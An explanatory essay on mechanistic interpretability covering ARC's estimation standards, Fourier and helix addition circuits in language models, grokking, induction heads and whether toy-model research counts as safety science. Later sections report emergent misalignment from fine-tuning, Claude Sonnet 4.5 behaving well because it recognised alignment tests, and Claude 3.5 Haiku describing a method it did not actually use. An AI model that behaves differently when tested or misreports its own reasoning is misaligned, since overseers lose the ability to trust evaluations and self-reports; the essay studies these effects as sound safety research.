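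One of the two ways the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges these estimates is by comparing them with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes beating sampling the goal of its research and introduces the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the network's structure, always does at least as well as sampling. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* presents beating sampling as a welcome, clear goal for interpretability, compared with earlier catchphrases such as "complete reverse-engineering of neural networks".

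The other way, surprise accounting, measures in bits how surprising the network's performance remains given an explanation. A fact with a one in two chance counts as one bit, and a fact with a one in 2¹¹ chance counts as 11. The total includes the coincidences noted in the explanation, plus whatever is still surprising afterwards. A network guessing at random has a 1/113 chance of getting each sum modulo 113 right, so each correct answer counts as 6.8 bits. Without any explanation, getting all 12,769 sums right is therefore a surprise of about 87,000 bits.

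Some surprise is unavoidable, because training selected the network for its performance. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. An explanation that lists many separate facts quickly reaches this limit, so brute force scores poorly under surprise accounting even when it yields a perfect estimate.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

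AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The family ARC has studied most consists of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Understanding, according to ARC | Accuracy of a hand-built version |
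|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | full | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | incomplete | 99% |

The ten-parameter network takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. In the hand-built version, which is the easiest to follow, the hidden neurons end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so only one of them is active. For 3 and then 1, they hold 0 and 2, and the network picks the second position. For 1 and then 3, the two values are swapped, and it picks the first.

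The trained network does nearly the same. Its decision depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to tell whether the network is right. The other two contain the boundary between right and wrong answers, so the network is accurate there only if a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal. They agree to about one part in 2¹¹. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this well by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

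The surprise adds up as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise remaining. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training and is "relatively comfortable" calling it a full understanding. The comparison is loose because ARC did not measure the amount of optimisation. The count also depends on which possibilities one considers equally likely beforehand. For example, a weight's sign adds one bit only if both signs were considered equally likely.

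For the network with 32 parameters, checking every region separately would already be too crude, so ARC used approximate symmetries between regions to reduce the work. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that the surprise is low enough.

In the network with 432 parameters, the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so checking them one by one is not feasible. ARC instead looked for meaningful features and found some. Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step (or 0 if all were negative), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. As the network reads 5, 9 and 7, neuron 2 holds 0, 5 and 9, and neuron 4 holds 5, 4 and 0.

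Another neuron holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. Two more do the same with one particular earlier number left out of the maximum. Maxima with one number left out are useful for this task because the lowest of them is the second-largest number. For 5, 9 and 7, the maximum is 9 without the 5 or the 7, and 7 without the 9. ARC built a network with 22 hidden neurons that uses all ten such maxima and gets 99% right.

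But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that fit no such pattern. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network, and it did not work out how the small errors in its descriptions add up. It therefore has no good estimate of the network's accuracy and does not claim to understand the network. A hand-built network that outperforms the trained one shows that the researchers understand the task. Nanda and colleagues' idealised formula is better evidence of understanding a trained network, because they could trace the formula's waves through the network's weights.

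The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. Researchers can explain a modular addition network with 227,000 parameters but not a network with 432. Part of the reason is that ARC applies a stricter standard to the smaller one. Modular addition is also an unusually regular task, and a large network can use whole groups of neurons for one frequency. A network with 16 neurons has too few for this, and most of them may have to serve several functions.

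### What has been solved since

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ended its account of AlgZoo with a challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as well as sampling does with the same computation. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, the method has to work on average over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights. People who took up the challenge described more of the circuit, including neurons that track the two largest numbers so far. But describing these patterns is not enough, because the estimate has to be derived from the weights. Later in 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still called good estimates for trained networks "challenging, even for tiny models".

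The progress has been on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the distribution of values in each layer from that of the layer before. It describes these distributions by their means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

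In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times lower mean squared error than sampling did with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order had higher error than sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the method beats sampling by a factor equal to the width when the required precision is high enough.

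The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1 in 5,695 to within 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event, and sampling would do worse than guessing zero. This is the practical argument for ARC's standard, since a test on samples can easily miss a rare but disastrous failure.

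Depth remains a problem even for random networks. The networks in the first phase of ARC's contest had 32 layers, and methods based purely on formulas lost to clever forms of sampling, according to *Predicting a network without running* (2026), an account by the contestant jamesrahenry. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula would have come about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, the two approaches performed almost equally well at this width and depth, so the networks may have been near the point where one approach overtakes the other.

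Trained networks also have structure that a method for random weights does not account for. ARC hopes to detect this structure as training creates it and give it to the estimator as advice. Winer writes that ARC does not yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

### Whether the standards are too high

One might object that scientists in other fields don't expect this much of an explanation. Physiologists understand how the heart pumps blood, although they measure a patient's blood pressure instead of calculating it from anatomy. By ordinary standards, the account of modular addition is very good. It describes a mechanism, fits the data with few adjustable numbers, and held up when Nanda and colleagues repeated their interventions on networks trained with other random seeds.

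Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that mathematicians and physicists meet its standard for understanding. Simulated billiard balls might unexpectedly gather on one side of the table, or a search method expected to succeed 1% of the time might succeed 99% of the time. In essentially every such case, he writes, people have eventually found an analysis whose predictions roughly match the results. They have not done this for language models. For example, nobody can calculate from the weights of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 how often it will solve problems of some simple type.

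This shows that the standard has precedent, though "eventually" makes the claim hard to refute, because any unexplained result may just need more time. The precedent also comes from fields with unusually simple rules. Christiano is confident that explanations for neural networks exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is about as tractable as training the networks below 50%, and the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

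The objection is stronger against proofs. Physicists rarely prove that their approximations hold in the worst case, and Gross and colleagues themselves suggest settling for the typical case.

ARC's standard is different from ordinary explanation, not just harder to meet, because a good estimate need not make sense to a person. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". Tracking cumulants through a random network gives an accurate estimate but no reason that anyone could put into words. The account of modular addition is easy to explain with a clock face, but nobody has used it to estimate that network's accuracy with less compute than running the network takes.

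How complete an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. Sharkey and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability seeks understanding "in order to accomplish concrete scientific and engineering goals". Features that hold up under ablation are enough to explain how a network adds. But a formula that explains 95% of the variance may not show whether a network will ever do something harmful, because it may be wrong about a rare input that causes harm. For addition modulo 113, one can check every input by running all 12,769 sums, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that.

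## What has reappeared in large language models

The small networks learned a single task from a table of examples. Language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text, and they need ordinary addition, in which sums don't wrap around. Circles are not an obvious tool for this, because on a circle with 100 positions, 60 and 160 are the same point.

### Waves with decimal periods

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, still found waves in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. After they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, it got 99.74% of withheld questions right.

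Applying the unembedding to the model's internal vector after each layer, instead of only after the last, showed how an answer formed. Between layers 20 and 30, the guess was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right number. Individual layers also had recognisable effects. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and the one in layer 45 raised the logits of numbers ending in 8, like the correct answer, 108.

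Across the test questions, the strongest fast waves in the logits had periods (the distance from one crest to the next) of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. There were also slow waves, with periods of up to 520, which raise the logits of numbers of roughly the right size. Addition needs both kinds of wave. If a wave of height 1 peaks at 108, its value at 109 is only 0.00007 lower when the period is 520, but 0.19 lower when the period is 10. The wave of period 10 has the same value at 98 and 118 as at 108, but the slow waves can rule those two out.

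Zhou and colleagues tested this by deleting either the slow or the fast waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the slow waves from the MLPs tended to make the model's answers off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers led to errors smaller than 6. So the MLPs mostly determine the size of the answer, and the attention layers mostly determine its remainders.

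In networks trained on modular addition, the frequencies differ from seed to seed. Here they are tied to decimal notation, and Zhou and colleagues found similar peaks in the number embeddings of other pre-trained models. The waves come from pre-training rather than from the addition questions. When the researchers trained the GPT-2-XL architecture on those questions from random weights, the waves did not appear, accuracy was 94.44%, and the wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) reached only 53.95% from random weights, but 100% with all five seeds when it started with frozen embeddings from the pre-trained model.

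Circles learned from text are less surprising than they sound. *How to win a beer with high-dimensional statistics* (Simon, 2026) describes Dhruva Karkada's work on the names of the months, whose vectors form a circle in language models. The vectors form a rough circle even in word2vec, a much older and simpler method, and a theory based on the statistics of the text predicts the shape. But Simon bet Karkada a beer that ten unrelated words could form an equally convincing circle. A vocabulary of 25,000 words contains about 3 × 10³⁷ sets of ten, and a search that repeatedly replaced the worst-placed word worked well. Nobody selected the months or the numbers that way, but a circle in a plot is still not evidence that the model uses it to calculate.

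Models that had not been fine-tuned on addition gave similar results. After seeing four worked examples, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) had the same kind of waves in their logits, and 93% and 73% of their errors, respectively, were multiples of 10. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights are not public, were multiples of 10. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use waves too, but the errors are weak evidence, since someone who forgets to carry a 1 on paper is also off by a multiple of 10.

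### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models without fine-tuning them. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. The researchers described the vector for a number a as a line plus four circles:

```
helix(a) = C × [ a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100 ]
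```

C is a fitted matrix that maps these nine values into the model's much larger internal space. With a single circle, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase. The angle gives the remainder and the height gives the size, so 60 and 160 sit at different heights.

To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix for a, and measured how far the logit of the answer for a rose. They compared this with inserting the real vector for a, and with a version of it reduced to its strongest directions by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for compressing data. Each figure is the largest effect at any layer:

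| Task | Real vector | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the real vector's effect, and it lost that effect when the researchers fitted it to numbers in a shuffled order. It did worse than PCA on three of the other tasks, so the vectors probably contain more structure that the model uses for those tasks.

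In one account of how GPT-J adds a and b, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14–18 then produce a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert it into logits. Of the model's 448 heads, 17 account for 80% of the heads' combined effect. At some layers, the nine-part helix for a + b matched the last position's vector better than a PCA with 27 directions.

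Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm. There is good evidence that GPT-J represents each input number as a helix and the sum as another helix, but they could not isolate the step between, in which the waves in a and b would have to be multiplied. The pizza algorithm also turns circles for a and b into a circle for the sum, so finding a circle for the sum does not show which of the two algorithms the model uses. The interventions also covered only sums that GPT-J got right, and it gets nearly a fifth of all the sums wrong.

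### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that the models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They first looked for the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. When they replaced the output of every other part with its average, the right answer's logit, measured relative to the highest logit, kept 96% of its strength, on a scale where 0 is the result of averaging every part. About 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough for a high score.

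Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each of these neurons was active. For 226 − 68, one active neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an input falls in some range. Each neuron whose pattern fits the problem adds a little to the logit for 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics". An automated test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. A match required an overlap of more than 0.6 between the problems that activated the neuron and those the rule covered.

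The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to results with a particular last digit follows a wave of period 10, cut off below some level, and a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 gives a rough estimate, as slow waves do. Nikankin and colleagues accept the Fourier features as part of the mechanism but dispute that the parts form one procedure that works for every pair of numbers. The models' many errors support their view on this point. The Fourier addition circuit gets every sum modulo 113 right, while GPT-J fails on about one in five sums of numbers with at most two digits.

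The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the explanations. The 96% measures how close a set of parts comes to being sufficient for the right answer, whatever those parts do. The 91% is the share of neurons that fit a description, and the 86% compares two ways of representing one input. None of them measures how often one could predict the model's answer to a sum, right or wrong, from the explanation.

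### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are each active only occasionally, which makes them easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influence one another, then checked parts of it by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

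The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One combines rough values of the inputs into a total of around 92. The other works on the last digits. In this path, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results pick out 95. Zhou and colleagues found much the same division into size and remainder in GPT-2-XL, although the feature for 6 and 9 here works more like an entry in a memorised table than like a rotation.

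When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1. The model presumably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and separately learned to add. Its explanation describes a correct method but is poor evidence of how it got the answer.

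The graphs are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, across all kinds of tasks, and that even a successful graph captures only part of what the model does. They don't say what share of the model's addition the two paths explain.

### Looking for the delay in pre-training

Grokking normally requires a network to train on the same examples many times, but language models train on most of their text about once. When small networks trained on fresh data at every step, their training loss and test loss fell together. Grokking is therefore unlikely to appear in an ordinary pre-training run, at least in the overall loss.

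In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Li, Fan and Zhou looked for grokking in smaller groups of data. They used saved checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative MLPs (the experts) and sends each token to only a few of them. OLMoE has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token. They sorted training examples by when the model's loss on them became low and stayed low, and compared these times with the model's progress on test questions in mathematics, programming and other areas. Test performance often kept improving after the loss on related training examples had levelled off, and the length of the lag differed between groups. They call this local grokking.

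They also recorded which experts each example passed through. Early on, each example mostly took its own route. Later, different examples shared more of their routes, and the choice of experts became more consistent from one layer to the next, even though the loss on those examples had stopped changing. Measures of this change, computed without any test data, tracked test performance.

The routes are decent evidence of reorganisation that the training loss does not show, but it is doubtful that this is grokking. In the modular addition experiments the training set is fixed, so late generalisation can only come from further training on the same examples. OLMoE was trained on new text throughout, so its later success on a kind of problem may come from later examples. Separating the two explanations would require stopping new data on that kind of problem and checking whether the model still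 improved.

Studies of arithmetic give some evidence against a hidden replacement of memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues followed the heuristics through training and found that they developed gradually and already explained most of the model's arithmetic early on. They found no sign that the heuristics had displaced an earlier mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that researchers have not shown that the quantitative results of grokking experiments carry over to large-scale pre-training, which differs in weight decay, amount of data and number of passes over that data.

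### Reasoning in two steps

The delay does return when researchers train a transformer on a fixed set of facts for long enough. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer network with GPT-2's design from random weights. They trained it on invented facts, each linking one entity to another, and on conclusions that combine two of those facts. For example, from "Ann's employer is Borel" and "Borel's home city is Lund", it should conclude that the home city of Ann's employer is Lund. The network had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

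The model fitted the training data early, but needed about 50 times as many training steps to get nearly all new conclusions right. The delay depended on the ratio of two-step conclusions to single facts in the training data. Raising this ratio sped up generalisation, but adding more of both in the same proportion did not. Circuit efficiency could explain this, because memorisation requires storing each extra conclusion, while a circuit that looks up one fact and then another can derive it without storing anything more.

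The researchers found such a circuit, in which the lower layers retrieve the entity in the middle (Borel) and the upper layers use it to retrieve the answer. The upper layers need their own copy of each fact used as a second step, and training stores that copy only if some conclusion in the training data uses the fact as a second step. The network therefore failed to generalise to facts it had seen alone but never in a two-step conclusion, however long it trained. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers helped. On another task, comparing an attribute of two entities, the network could look up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, and it generalised even to facts it had never seen in a comparison.

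Real text rarely contains such a high ratio of conclusions to facts. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) raised the ratio by adding generated facts and conclusions to a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and reached 95–100% accuracy. Even false additions could help, apparently because they still required the network to combine facts. Grokking is therefore not limited to arithmetic or invented data. But these results depend on a curated data set and a great many passes through it, so they are better evidence of what a transformer can learn than of what happens in ordinary pre-training.

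### Induction heads and other sudden changes

The best-known sudden change inside language models involves induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. If "Marie Curie" has appeared once and "Marie" comes up again, an induction head raises the logit for "Curie". This mechanism requires two heads in different layers. The first records, at each token's position, which token came before it. The second attends to a position where that recorded token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

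Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked induction heads during the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The heads formed in a short window, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and the loss curve had a visible bump in that window. They measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within the same window, then hardly changed.

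One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, did not have this jump. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, the jump appeared in one-layer models too, and came earlier in larger ones. Removing the heads from small models also removed most of the benefit. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the heads and the jump appear at the same time.

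This change resembles grokking in that it is sudden and a circuit underlies it, but there is no delay after memorisation, since the model improves on old and new text together. A score for induction heads, measured on repeated random tokens, gives little warning of the change because it rises at about the same time as the ability the heads explain.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites two cases in which other internal changes came before improvements in performance. Chen and colleagues found that attention heads in models trained to fill in missing words began to follow grammatical relations during a sharp drop in loss, before the models improved on a grammar test. To test the causal link, they discouraged these attention patterns during training, and the models did not acquire the grammatical ability. Zucchet and colleagues found that circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau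 in performance, which was followed by rapid improvement.

Tran's *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* measures how strongly attention heads tie together the words of a technical term such as "screen reader". The score can be computed without first reverse-engineering a circuit, and it averaged 0.74 for real terms and 0.26 for nonsense terms. In 90% of comparisons in the language model OLMo-1B, the score rose before the model used the terms correctly. The figure was 73% in a set of small GPT-2 models.

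The correlation between the score and performance, however, fell from 0.57 early in training to −0.20 later. Removing the highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in a model with 160 million parameters but raised it by 33.3 points in one with 2.8 billion. A monitor calibrated on the smaller model or on early checkpoints would have been misleading when applied to the larger model or to later checkpoints.

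### Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning can cause a change of more direct concern for safety. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the effect easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Training on data such as bad medical advice produced models that gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter model, they froze the original weights and trained only a rank-1 adapter, which is added to a single weight matrix, reads from one direction in the model's internal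 space and writes to another.

Because the adapter had so few trainable parameters, the researchers could follow the direction it wrote from step to step. The direction changed slowly at first, then rotated sharply within a short stretch of training, around a peak in gradient size. It was harder to tell when misaligned answers emerged, because the adapter was still weak at that point. When the researchers scaled up the adapter from each checkpoint, misaligned answers went from rare to common over the same short stretch. At its ordinary strength, the adapter's effect on behaviour grew more gradually.

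Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, measured the change in the models' answers directly and found that it came after the peak in the size of the gradient, which one can compute without knowing what the model is learning. A peak shows only that something is changing quickly, so before treating it as an early warning of misalignment, one would need to know how often harmless fine-tuning produces similar peaks.

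As in modular addition, the weights changed quickly in a way that ordinary tests of behaviour can miss at the time. But this is not grokking, because the researchers did not find a long period in which the model had fitted the bad advice while still behaving well elsewhere, followed by a sudden spread of bad behaviour.

### A method that began with modular arithmetic

Methods, as well as findings, have moved from modular addition to language models. An example is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, which compares inputs by how the network's output on each depends on the weights:

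```
K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′)
```

K is large if small weight changes that alter the output for x also alter the output for x′. In the lazy training described earlier, the gradients at the starting weights determine what the network learns. Most real networks leave that regime, but *finding features in neural networks with the empirical ntk* describes the hypothesis that gradients taken at the end of training can still approximate the finished network well. Researchers have confirmed this in some cases but do not know in general when it holds.

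If it does hold, the strongest eigenvectors of K, which are patterns across the inputs, might correspond to the features that the network uses. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tested this on modular addition, where the right features are known. The strongest eigenvectors matched the waves, and in a one-layer transformer they matched the frequencies that the network had learned with each seed. When a network trained on addition modulo 29 grokked, at around epoch 90, a new gap opened in the list of eigenvalues, which measure the strength of each pattern. The version of the paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 extends the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, and reports eigenvectors that also seem to correspond to interpretable features.

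On 25 November 2026, Lin (2026) announced in *Progress Report* that she was giving the eNTK lower priority as a way of finding features. She had first tried to work out whether two effects seen in modular arithmetic should also appear in other settings. One is the gap that opens once the network has learned its features, and the other is the rotation of the eigenvectors towards those features during learning. She used mean-field theory, which treats each neuron in a very wide network as responding to the average effect of the rest. She reworked an earlier analysis of a trained modular arithmetic network and did a new one that follows the network as it learns.

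Modular addition suits this kind of theory unusually well. *Mean field sequence*, a series of posts on the approach, argues that the approach would have yielded the Fourier addition algorithm even if nobody had reverse-engineered a network. Modular addition also suits the eNTK, because researchers can check each eigenvector against a known wave. No list of correct features exists for Gemma, so Lin could say only that some of the eigenvectors appeared interpretable.

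## Whether understanding tiny models counts as safety science

Nanda and Lieberum posted *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, their analysis of the modular addition network, on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for safety research. A commenter called orthonormal ranked it among the most significant work of recent years in alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Nanda replied that he would not rank it that highly. More than a year later, he wrote in a self-review of the post that he was very proud of the work but that people often overrate it.

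Neither of them disputed what the network does, but they disagreed about how much the result matters for safety. That depends partly on what counts as safety science.

### Three criteria

The simplest criterion is whether the research studies dangerous behaviour or its causes. A network that adds numbers modulo 113 does nothing dangerous, so research on it would not count. This criterion is easy to apply but gives odd results. Engineers bend small metal samples until they crack to find out how long an aircraft wing will last, and this is safety research even though the samples are never part of an aircraft. The criterion would also include a careless study of a deceptive chatbot, even if nobody learned anything from it.

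An alternative test is whether the results change what developers of powerful models do. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a case that clearly passes. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that was associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

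Nobody has reported a comparable effect of the Fourier addition circuit. The work's influence has come through attracting researchers and prompting further research. Nanda counted over 100 citations in less than a year, many of them routine, and at least one researcher he supervised said the work had led him to enter the field. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. The criterion can also be applied only in hindsight, so it gives little help to someone choosing what to study.

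A third possible criterion is whether research builds knowledge that safety methods will need. Elhage and colleagues had a similar aim when they started with the simplest transformers, hoping to find patterns that researchers could later apply to larger ones. By this criterion, whether work on tiny models counts as safety science depends on which methods turn out to matter. If safety requires complete explanations of networks, small networks are the natural place to learn how to produce them. If simple tools and partial understanding are enough, safety teams won't need most of what researchers learned about how small networks use sines and cosines.

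| Criterion | Fourier addition circuit | Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies dangerous behaviour | no | yes |
| Changes what developers do | only indirectly | yes |
| Builds knowledge that safety methods need | yes, if they need full explanations | yes, if later models also recognise tests |

The third criterion is the most useful for choosing research in advance, but almost any study of neural networks could pass it with a vague enough story. It is a real test only if researchers say which method needs the knowledge and how they would know they had gained it. Similarly, Google DeepMind's team wants each project to have a "North Star", a stepping-stone towards making advanced AI go well, and a "proxy task", an objective test that tracks progress towards it. The team doesn't rule out toy models, but it holds projects that use them to a higher standard for both.

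Tiny models might supply four things that safety methods need: proof that trained networks can be understood, a place to test methods, early warning of new abilities, and eventually assurance that nothing harmful is hidden in a model.

### Proof that trained networks can be read

The argument from existence has two premises and two conclusions, the second much bolder than the first:

1. Ordinary training produced an algorithm that nobody had designed or predicted.
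2. Researchers recovered this algorithm from the weights and confirmed it by intervening on the network.
3. Therefore at least some trained networks contain algorithms that people can recover.
4. Therefore people can probably recover the algorithms in large models too.

Nanda considers the third step the main impact of the work. Before it, it was reasonable to suspect that gradient descent produces networks too tangled for anyone to ever understand. He also says he picked, partly by accident, a problem that people cared about for other reasons and where interpretability was unusually easy.

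The main objection to the fourth step is that the model was easy to interpret. Its task had exact answers and no noise, and the mathematics it required was already in textbooks. Nanda thinks people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret a real model, even a one-layer language model.

Stephen Casper of MIT, who co-wrote the survey of open problems with Sharkey and colleagues, made a related criticism in 2023 in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers with practical problems. He also argued that toy problems hide the hardest step in explaining how a network does a complicated task, which is coming up with the right hypothesis, because a person can guess the algorithm for a simple task and then check the guess.

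Casper also challenged researchers to explain two small networks trained on rules he kept secret. One was an image classifier, and the other was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out both rules within a few months, although their account of how the transformer applied its rule was partly conjecture. Their success counts against the suspicion that researchers can only explain a network if they already know its task. It is weaker evidence about whether such work can scale to larger networks, because both networks were small and each had learned a rule that one person had written down.

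Defenders can also reply that knowing the mathematics does not show that a network will use it. In his review, Nanda hoped the algorithm would be relevant to how language models add. Researchers have since found waves in several language models, though nobody has isolated the operation that would multiply them. The fourth step therefore has more support now than when he wrote, at least for arithmetic.

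The existence-proof argument justifies the original study better than it justifies similar later ones, because an existence proof only has to succeed once. Nanda describes work on small algorithmic networks as "largely played out" and doubts that further demonstrations would add much.

### A place to test methods

Researchers can also test new methods on modular addition, as Lin did in work on the neural tangent kernel. They can check whether a method finds the known frequencies, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

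Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, use small models for a similar purpose. They want to read a network's weights like a computer program, with each weight meaning the same thing in every context. One obstacle is that a model has to pass many features through a space with fewer dimensions, so two unrelated features can have a large weight between them just because their directions overlap. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model's behaviour.

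Anthropic researchers had already suspected interference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many pairs of connected features were never active together across millions of tokens, but they had no further evidence. Small models made the question precise enough to study. In a toy model, where they knew which circuit the network was supposed to learn, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to that circuit. Turner and colleagues then trained a one-layer language model in which they could examine particular weights and measure how much each one helped or hurt.

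A method can pass such tests and still disappoint on a large model. The best-known example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the excitement in 2023 when the method found a feature for God in a model with only 512 neurons. On larger models, different teams got different features from the same network, and a feature that seemed to mean God might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

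Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but found this largely false. The team had been measuring how accurately the features reconstructed the model's activity, and now thinks it would have learned more by testing the features on useful tasks from the start.

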